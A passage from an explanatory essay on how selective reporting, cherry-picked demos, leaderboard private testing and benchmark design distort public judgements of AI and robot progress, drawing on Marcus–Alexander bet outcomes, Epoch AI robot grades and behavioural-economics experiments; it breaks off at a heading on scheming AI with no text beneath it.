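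Alexander won, but his forecast was too optimistic. In 2022 he expected such problems to disappear after "a few months of future research", but they were still there a year and a half later by the outside graders' standard. Vitor was wrong by more, since he had doubted that generators would overcome them even in three years.

### What Alexander inferred and why Marcus objected

Alexander saw the result as part of a longer history in which sceptics kept naming things that AI could never do without real understanding, such as adding 2 and 1, and AI kept doing them through better pattern-matching. He thought this supported his view that understanding is only deeper pattern-matching. He also reported a failure that seemed to count against this view. When he asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding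 a key, 4o couldn't get it quite right. He suggested that the model had trouble handling so many details at once, and that it would succeed once it could draw part of a picture, check the request and continue. He admitted he couldn't prove this.

Marcus replied that Alexander had proved a modest claim and then claimed to have proved a much larger one. Success on some requests that involve combining parts doesn't establish mastery of all of them. The five requests had also been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer could have made extra training pictures to fix those exact problems. Different mechanisms can also produce the same picture, so a few pictures aren't enough to identify the mechanism.

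Marcus offered no evidence that anyone had trained on the five requests, and one of his tests suggests that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. He asked 4o for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and it drew this correctly. But he was right that the bet didn't show mastery, as Alexander's fox example confirms.

The disagreement about understanding is harder to settle with pictures. Vitor had argued that the task required an internal model of the world, which such systems lacked. Since they succeeded, either the task doesn't require a world model or the systems now have something like one, and we can't tell which from the pictures. Vitor had also called the problem "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would amount to solving AI as a whole. The 2025 result is good evidence against that, because the model that drew the five scenes still failed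 at many other things.

Marcus's counterexamples also have a sampling problem. In one, 4o failed four consecutive times to draw the row of five odd characters. Marcus and Alexander could have tested identical systems and reported opposite results, because a generator with a 15% success rate on that request would have a 52% chance of failing four times in a row and an 80% chance of passing Alexander's rule of one correct picture in ten.

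### Later generators and Marcus's failing requests

Marcus had been collecting failures since 2022, often with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, so later models can be checked against his list. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) gave ChatGPT 17 of their old requests in July 2025. It had three chances at each, and Davis described the problem after each wrong picture. ChatGPT had failed on 11 of the 17 in November 2024. Eight months later it failed on only four of those, plus one new request that Davis added. He called the system "very substantially improved", and his judgement carries extra weight because he had helped to publicise its failures.

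ChatGPT had become good at putting a human ear on a rabbit, but four of its five remaining failures were mistakes about how objects work. Three involved a bicycle's pedals or chain, including one where the prompt asked for both pedals in positions a rider could use. In the fourth, a coffee cup full of holes still held coffee.

Marcus's most famous request was for a horse riding an astronaut, the reverse of a common demonstration picture. In *Image generation*, published in June 2025, Marcus reported that Google's Imagen 4 failed all four times. By the end of that year, newer systems could draw it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT image model matches Google's Nano Banana Pro* describes a test in which the new ChatGPT model and Nano Banana Pro both put the horse on top, while the older 4o image model failed with the same wording. But the request stated in several ways, partly in capital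 letters, that the horse was the rider. Marcus had warned that users can get what they want by changing the wording, and that what matters is whether a system interprets an ordinary request correctly.

The picture that Willison posted in April 2026 partly answers him. The prompt was one plain sentence with no capitals requesting the horse, astronaut, pelican and bicycle, followed by a remark that the scene should look chaotic. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) describes the generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, as reasoning first, which loosely fits Alexander's guess that planning would help. But this is only one picture, and people are more likely to post the attempts that work.

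The same generator has failed at simpler things. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked for a spider without its left front leg and got one missing a different leg. Attempts to correct it produced a five-legged spider with a fragment of another leg floating nearby. A more experienced user later got the right picture after a few attempts. The generator can therefore draw this spider, but not reliably, so someone could honestly cite it as a success or a failure.

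The bet showed that by mid-2025 image generators could follow short requests with several related objects, even though AI as a whole had not been solved. In later tests, generators also handled many of Marcus's own examples, but none of those tests repeated his row of five characters. His prediction that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 remains open.

The bet settled very little about anything else. It included no mathematics, programming or physical tasks. Someone who wants to know whether AI can plan a project or clean a kitchen would have to test those things.

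### How Epoch AI graded robots

Robot videos raise the same problems, and mistakes about them can be more expensive. Rivière and Denain examined 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each, they asked how reliably robots succeed, how fast they are compared with people, what they cost, what constraints they need, and whether they can cope with new environments and objects. Rivière and Denain call that last ability transfer, although it is closer to range because the task is the same and the setting is new. They gave each task one of five grades.

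| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Individual skills work, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Handling packages on a conveyor belt; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
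| Pilot deployment | Real use within a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items; navigating underwater |

These questions often change what a video seems to show. In what looks like a demonstration of a general household skill, a robot from Physical Intelligence put a key in a lock and turned it. It lined up the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests to Rivière and Denain that the company had trained it on those particular locks. It was also about five times slower than a person, and the company showed no other locks. In a furniture demonstration, a robot positioned planks for a simple shelf, but a person drove all the screws and the last plank had special handles.

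Longer trials give much better evidence. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. These results are strong evidence of reliability, but Rivière and Denain still graded laundry folding as validated only in the laboratory, because household clothes are less uniform than towels and napkins. Physical Intelligence had better evidence of range. Its robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, succeeding with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans.

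Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that a robot's skills transfer unless a company explicitly shows that they do. In most demonstrations, developers have specially trained the robot for one task in one setting, so its success is evidence mainly about that setting. That is enough for a warehouse, where the owners can arrange the building around the robot, but not for a household, where people buy new pans and move the furniture. Even a robot that works in unfamiliar kitchens may fail when the dishwasher is almost full or a plate has dried food on it, and nobody had tested such variations.

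A slow robot can still be useful. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but they can work for 20 hours a day. At a third of human speed, a robot would do nearly seven hours of human work a day, though at a tenth it would do only two. Slowness can also hide a missing ability, as roboticists explain in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). A robot that moves slowly can rely on controlling its position and hardly needs to control how hard it pushes. At human speed, a small error with a stiff, heavy arm can break something.

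Quanta Magazine asked the makers of two leading humanoids whether their robots could handle any stairs or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics replied "Not reliably", and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was totally solved. A video of a robot opening one door doesn't show that it can reliably open others.

A video also can't show which part of a robot system is responsible for its success. Anthropic found that its general-purpose models handled objects far better when they supervised a specialised robot controller than when they moved the arm directly. But the combination usually did worse than the controller alone, so someone watching it might give the general-purpose model too much credit. The strongest models did, however, help with tasks that the controller couldn't manage by itself.

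Epoch AI's grades also have weaknesses. They are judgements, based partly on companies' claims about their own products. Rivière and Denain inferred the reliability of underwater robots from years of commercial use, because nobody publishes the figures. Some grades also combine evidence from several robots. The grade for carrying a person through a building describes the field as a whole, because no single robot had shown every skill needed.

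Caution about demonstrations can also lead people to expect too little. The roboticist Benjie Holson designed 15 household challenges that he thought would require new abilities, such as sensing force, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, using only cameras, he told *Scientific American* in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. He had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

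Holson still doubts that the same robots would cope with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimates that each step towards more general ability takes about ten times as much data. He compares the robots with Waymo's self-driving cars, which were on public roads in 2009, although he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

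## Experiments on how people generalise from what they see

Brooks argued from everyday examples that people see a performance and infer a wider competence. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured this habit in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects from arithmetic to moral philosophy.

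In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimates. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program to find pairs likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those in later rounds. The full set of judgements exaggerates how readily people generalise, but it is useful for studying which answers they generalise from.

People's reactions were fairly predictable. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on most of the judgements and tested it on 492 other pairs. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A program that used only whether the model's first answer was right managed 60%, and guessing would give 50%. So people were responding to what the questions were about, not just to whether the answer was right.

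BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to change their beliefs after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. For random pairs of questions, the predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people are unlikely to change their minds about whether a model can do complex chemistry when it answers a basic question about colour correctly, but are more likely to when it gets that question wrong.

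This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it is often wrong about language models. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly calculated a quantity in economics but failed a basic arithmetic question. It also kept track of one football player through a series of position swaps, then failed an almost identical question about another player. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) also warns researchers that a model can pass one test of a concept and fail another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy.

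### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can be less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user works out that the weaker model can do only arithmetic and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. The user assumes that the stronger model can do all mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses more than one, the weaker model is more useful.

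To see whether this happens with real models, they used BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight models after seeing one answer from each. They then scored those beliefs against the models' actual answers:

- if the model was right, the score is b
- if the model was wrong, the score is α(1 − b)

Here b is the estimated belief that the model will be right, and α is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. Someone who weighs errors this way should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The total is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

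With a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. With a threshold of 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high.

The reversal is weak evidence that GPT-4 would do more harm. The gap is only 0.013, and it depends on beliefs estimated by BERT. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt, 1 − b, on the questions a model got wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. They would have trusted Alpaca's wrong answers almost as much, so the scores show that people were bad at anticipating either model's errors. Because of the rescaling, the scores also don't reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes.

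All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with models from 2025 or 2026. Current models would answer many more of the questions correctly, so we can infer little about them from the scores. People may also generalise differently now that they have more experience with AI, as Vafa and colleagues expected they would.

### Why an easy mistake costs more trust

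In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), the economists Dreyfuss and Raux propose that many of these errors come from human projection, the assumption that whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI. Among people, failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, because able people almost never do it. A likelihood ratio with invented figures shows why the same rule fails for a jagged system.

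| Who fails, and at what | Chance of failure if able | Chance of failure if weak | Likelihood ratio for "weak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, easy task | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Person, hard task | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Jagged system, task easy for people | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Jagged system, task hard for people | 10% | 30% | 3 |

Failing an easy task is about eleven times stronger evidence of weakness than failing a hard one for the person, but the two are equally strong evidence for this system, because its failures are unrelated to what people find difficult. Someone who judges the system as they would a person will give too much weight to its failures on easy tasks and too little to its failures on hard ones.

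Dreyfuss and Raux found a real case close to this one. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, and measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right overall, but it failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

They then paid 911 other people to predict ChatGPT's results accurately. On average, people predicted that it would solve 80% of the problems, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

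In the next stage, about 800 people saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for another. A failure lowered their predictions more when the problem was easy for people, but the difference was small. The easy problems had an average difficulty of 9 and the hard ones 77. At the measured rate of 0.076 percentage points per point of difficulty, failing an easy problem lowered predictions about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. Difficulty mattered more for successes, where the rate was 0.164. A success on a hard problem raised predictions about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. In this experiment, people were more inclined to read too much into a success on a hard problem than into a failure on an easy one.

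People also project human choices onto AI, as well as human ideas of difficulty. In a laboratory experiment with GPT-4o, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's predictions of the model's choices were closer to other people's choices than to its actual ones.

### What happens when people can learn from experience

People might stop projecting after using a system for a while. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and showed them the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the problems marked blue and 23% of those marked green, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each colour.

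The best choice is to give blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything gives 13.2. Someone who projects is likely to use the AI for everything, because its success on the hard green problems suggests high ability, and an able person would also be better at the easy ones.

In one group of 59 participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers. Of these, 55% made the best choice and 34% used the AI for everything. In another group of 58, the experimenters described the AI as a neutral black box, and 73% made the best choice while 15% used the AI for everything. Most people learned the pattern, but the human-like presentation seems to have made it harder to learn. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

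In a field experiment with 905 current or expecting parents, Dreyfuss and Raux compared the effects of real mistakes by a parenting chatbot called Dewey. Parents had rated the mistaken answers equally useless but not equally reasonable. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second then used it, or about 6 and 15 people. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the less reasonable mistakes probably drove some parents away from a chatbot that would have helped them.

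A newer experiment did not find the extra penalty for easy mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI that drew diagrams. The researchers planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the AI less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

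The two findings may be compatible, because a 5-point difference in belief could easily affect use too little for an experiment of this size to detect. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) also suggests that the failure itself matters more than how easy the task was. Participants rated an AI that looked for people in images. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone easy to see lowered it by only about 12 points more. Failing at an easy task probably does some extra damage to trust in some settings, but these results don't support treating the effect as large or universal.

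### Evidence that people did not see

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose what participants saw. Outside the laboratory, people depend on companies, journalists and friends, who pass on some results more readily than others. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people allow for this selection. His experiment used numbers instead of AI so that he could calculate the correct answer.

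A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the guessed side of 100, and added others only if needed to show at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it. Someone who guessed "above" could therefore work out that any hidden number was below 100, and so was 70 on average.

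In one round, participants who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, while two numbers stayed hidden. The best estimate counts each hidden number as 70, which gives (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. The visible numbers alone average 130. The 74 people in this condition gave an average estimate of 119.4. A control group of 38 people, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, gave an average estimate of 109.8.

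Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. Over eight rounds, hiding the numbers raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the method of analysis. Across this condition and two similar ones, 60% of participants either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers completely, so the average effect doesn't describe most of them. Feedback on six practice rounds made no difference. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut neglect by about half, which suggests that many people could have made the correction but hadn't thought of it.

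People watching an AI demonstration have a harder task than Enke's participants. They don't know how many attempts the company made or which ones it left out, so even someone who remembers that attempts are missing can't calculate how much to correct for them. The experiment shows that people neglect missing evidence even when they know the selection rule and get paid for accuracy, but it doesn't measure how large the resulting errors about AI are.

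### Counting one source several times

People also tend to treat repeated information as new. In Enke and Zimmermann (2019), *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container, using numbers from four equally reliable computers. One group saw the four numbers directly. The other saw computer A's number and three averages, each combining A's number with one of the others. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's number can work out the other three from the averages.

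In one task, the first group saw the numbers 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw each number averaged with A's 12, which gave 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. These average about 9.9, because A's high number is included in all of them. The median estimate was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

Enke and Zimmermann used a similar scale, on which 0 means fully allowing for the repetition and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 for the 47 people who saw averages and 0.05 for the 47 who saw the original numbers. Tripling the payment for accuracy made little difference. But the median fell to zero when there were only two computers and one average. Most people could do the arithmetic but had trouble noticing the repetition when they had several reports to combine.

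Double-counting pulls beliefs towards the shared source's estimate, whether that estimate is too high or too low. Ten articles about one company's announcement can make AI look more capable than the announcement justifies, and ten posts about the same badly drawn spider can make it look less capable than the drawing justifies.

### Whether users of different products see different progress

None of these experiments asked people how fast AI was improving or compared users of different products. Users of free chatbots, image generators and coding agents would plausibly judge the pace differently from one another. People usually support this idea with anecdotes, which can't show how common or how large the difference is.

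The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how such a difference could arise. Suppose a model's capability rises from 4 to 6. Its success rate goes from 98.2% to 99.8% on questions with a difficulty of 0, and from 50% to 88% on tasks with a difficulty of 4. Someone who asks 20 of the easy questions a week would go from seeing a mistake about every three weeks to seeing one about every 20 weeks, and might well not notice. Someone who sets 20 of the harder tasks a week would see failures drop from ten a week to two or three. Both people could describe their experience accurately and still disagree about whether AI had improved much.

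A survey of the two groups would not show that the products caused the disagreement, because people who already expect rapid progress are probably more likely to pay for a coding agent. Researchers could instead give coding agents to a random half of a group of volunteers, wait through several model releases, and ask everyone to predict AI's next results in coding, image generation and robotics. If the half with agents predicted faster progress than the other half in robotics as well as coding, they would be generalising from coding, and the later results would show whether they were right to do so.

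## Selective evidence on both sides of the debate

A true report about AI can be very weak evidence if someone picked it from many possible reports. A company can publish its best result, and a critic can publish a chatbot's worst answer, without either saying anything false. Many participants in Enke's experiment neglected hidden numbers even though they knew the rule for hiding them, and readers of AI news seldom know how the reports they see were selected.

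### How the choice of facts changes their meaning

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can make only true statements but can leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty boxes to have one. The stamp is real evidence, but if the buyer took every such sign at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make the buyer believe anything.

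Yudkowsky's essay also gives a simpler case. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Three possible rules for choosing them give very different answers.

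| The speaker's rule | Odds | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Choose three flips in advance and report how they land | 8 to 1 for heads | 89% |
| Report any three heads, if there are at least three | 1.4 to 1 for heads | 59% |
| Report every head | 16 to 1 for tails | 6% |

Under the first rule, each head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails, so three heads are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely. Under the second, the report is weak evidence because even a coin that favours tails produces at least three heads in ten flips 70% of the time. Under the third, the listener can work out that the other seven flips were tails.

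A listener should therefore ask not only whether the statement is true, but also how likely this speaker was to make it in each case. What the speaker leaves out can be informative too. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky added that a listener's confidence should rise as the arguer keeps producing points and drop sharply when he stops, because stopping suggests he has no more. Similarly, *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, an essay on Gwern's website, uses a statistical model in which a weak argument for a claim can reasonably lower someone's belief in it. If a robotics company's best footage shows a robot slowly placing one cup on a shelf, viewers can reasonably become less confident that its robots are ready for kitchens.

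### One success from twenty attempts

Suppose system X completes a task 80% of the time and system Y completes it 10% of the time. A company has one of the two, and at first we think each is equally likely. If we pick one attempt at random and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8 to 1 in favour of X. The probability that the company has X rises from 50% to 89%.

Now suppose the company makes 20 attempts in private and shows us a success if it gets one. X is almost certain to produce at least one success, and the probability that Y does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.14 to 1, so the probability that the company has X rises from 50% to 53%.

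| Private attempts | Chance of at least one success with X | Chance of at least one success with Y | Likelihood ratio for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 41% | 2.4 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 65% | 1.5 |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 88% | 1.14 |

The video is the same in every row. Someone who assumes it took one attempt when it took 20 will mistake almost no evidence for strong evidence.

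Selective evidence weakens claims about reliability, but one genuine success is still enough to prove that the task is possible.

Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss all unwelcome evidence. Someone who knows a debate well has probably already heard the best arguments for their own side, so they can't assume that hidden facts would cancel out an opponent's point. In the example, 1.14 is still slightly more than 1.

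### When a seller has reason to reveal everything

Selective reporting doesn't always work, because the audience can treat silence as bad news. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, and disclosure costs nothing, the salesman discloses everything that matters.

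Suppose, for example, that products have a quality from 1 to 10, all equally common, and sellers can prove their product's quality or stay silent. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 5.5, sellers whose products are 6 or above will prove it. Buyers then realise that silence means 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 prove it too. The average among silent sellers falls to 2, so those with a 3 prove it, and then those with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from proving their product's quality.

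This gives developers a reason to report results on benchmarks that all their competitors use, because readers will notice a missing score. It gives them much less reason to reveal private attempts, such as the other 19 when a company films 20 and shows one, because Milgrom's result applies only if the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He left open the case where the buyer can't verify how many facts the seller has. In that case, a seller with bad results can pretend to have none, and buyers can't punish the silence as severely.

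Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. Buyers in these models are never fooled on average. If a company ran 40 comparable tests for an AI launch and published ten, a reader could sensibly apply the same rule and assume that none of the other 30 went better than the weakest of the ten.

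### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena, then one of the most influential AI leaderboards. The site's users type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, with more credit for beating strong opponents.

Singh and colleagues found that the leaderboard let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

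Choosing the highest score among many versions of a model exaggerates its quality, even if the versions are identical. Each version gets a limited number of votes, so its score depends partly on luck, and the highest-scoring version was probably lucky. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by secretly submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

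The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the gap of 17 points is not surprising. Margins of that size imply that scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best score among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high on average.

Real versions of a model differ, so a company that tests many and releases the best one may well give its customers a better model. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. But the company's published score will still tend to exaggerate the improvement, and a competitor that submits only one version gets no such boost. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one the public can use.

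The size of the advantage in practice is unclear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Most of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. The experiment with identical copies is more convincing than the simulation because it used real votes and needed no assumptions about how much versions differ.

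Access to the leaderboard's data can also raise scores. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits for other tasks were limited, so a higher score on such a leaderboard may show only that a model has learned to please its voters.

### Benchmarks without margins of error

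Scores on standard benchmarks also depend partly on luck. Suppose two models would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly. On a random test of 100 questions, their scores would differ by six points or more about a third of the time. A developer could truthfully report such a gap as a lead.

A margin of error would make readers more cautious, but most benchmark papers don't report one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

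Bean and colleagues also examined how researchers chose the questions. In 12.3% of cases, all the questions came from datasets that were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0%, some did. Only 17.1% of cases involved any random sampling. Convenient questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME mathematics contest, for example, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Good results on it don't show that a model can handle the larger numbers in an engineering problem.

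The missing margins of error don't mean that most published comparisons are wrong. If a benchmark has thousands of questions, luck has little effect on the scores, even when no one reports a margin of error. The review covers papers that introduce benchmarks, which differ from companies' launch announcements. Two reviewers who examined the same paper agreed only moderately, so the figures for categories that required judgement are less certain than their decimal places suggest.

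### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

People can also choose between results from different testing software. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with the two harnesses described earlier, only one of which preserved the model's hidden reasoning. ARC Prize published the results at all six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with preserved reasoning |
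|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Someone could truthfully say that Astra scored 17.5%, 62.7% or 99.9%. OpenAI used 99.9% in its launch announcement. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the news site The Next Web reports that many people compared this figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and admits that its own coverage did too. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, unlike Astra's 99.9%. With that harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, or about 55 points. The mismatched comparison overstates this increase by about 37 points.

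Both of Astra's headline scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. The 99.9% score is more relevant to customers who will use those features, and it also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with the standard harness, the improvement from Sol to Astra was very large.

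The figures in a launch announcement can also change after publication. According to TNW, the magazine *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five results had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers used the word "benchmaxxing" for repeating tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that scores routinely change just before a launch because developers are still adjusting the model and the test. Either way, readers who see only the final number can't tell how many others the company could have published.

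### Failures need the same treatment

Critics of AI also choose what to show, which weakens their evidence too. In the example with systems X and Y, one random failure favours Y by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. But X, which succeeds 80% of the time, has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts. A failure picked from 20 attempts therefore favours Y by only about 1.01 to 1.

A popular chatbot receives an enormous number of requests. If it made a ridiculous mistake once in every 10,000 requests, a billion requests would produce 100,000 such mistakes. The hundred funniest would show what kinds of mistakes the system makes but almost nothing about how often it makes them. Davis's list of failed image requests became much more informative when he ran all 17 again and counted how many still failed.

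Reading both sides corrects for selective evidence better on some questions than on others. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on a version of this, since each side has a reason to present the evidence that the other would leave out. But suppose an enthusiast shows us one success from the 20 attempts and a critic shows us one failure. The chance that the attempts include at least one of each is 99% for X and 88% for Y, so seeing both favours X by only about 1.13 to 1. We still can't tell an 80% success rate from a 10% one, because neither side has told us how many of the attempts succeeded.

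A reported failure can also come from the test software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% on the benchmark's public puzzles. The official test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the score rose to 38.3%.

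The lower score was partly due to the harness's poor memory, so it didn't prove that the model couldn't learn an unfamiliar game. But the model's weakness was also partly real, since OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

OpenAI began its investigation because the score looked too low. If developers check surprising failures more carefully than surprising successes, they will correct more of the errors that lower their scores than of the errors that raise them. Published scores will then be too high on average, even if every correction is right.

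### Which benchmarks people build

The choice of benchmark can make AI look weak even before anyone selects which results to cite. ARC Prize designs its puzzles to measure the remaining gap between AI and a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. It includes only puzzles that people can solve, and plans harder tests as AI improves, so low early scores are partly a result of this policy. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on the current puzzles, which is evidence of a real weakness but not of how common such weaknesses are. Epoch AI observed that benchmarks also tend to attract more attention when leading models fail them.

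METR had the opposite worry when it compared time horizons across fields: that people tend to build benchmarks in domains where AI is about to improve. Researchers can't use a test to compare models if every model scores zero on it for five years, so they have an incentive to choose tasks that models can almost do.

Both worries can be right, because one concerns the level of performance and the other concerns the rate of improvement. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task:

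| Kinds of task | Success today | Success in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 that AI already does well | 95% | 95% |
| 30 that AI is about to learn | 10% | 90% |
| 30 that will stay difficult | 10% | 10% |
| Average of all 100 | 44% | 68% |

If researchers build benchmarks only for the 30 kinds of task that AI is about to learn, the scores will rise from 10% to 90%. Today's 10% makes AI look much worse than it is across all the tasks, and the 80-point rise makes its progress look more than three times as fast as it is. A sceptic could cite the 10% and an enthusiast the 80-point rise, using the same benchmarks.

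The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real proportions. Measuring them would require a list of tasks chosen without regard to how well AI does them, which Narayanan also wanted for testing Moravec's paradox.

### Anecdotes about scheming AI

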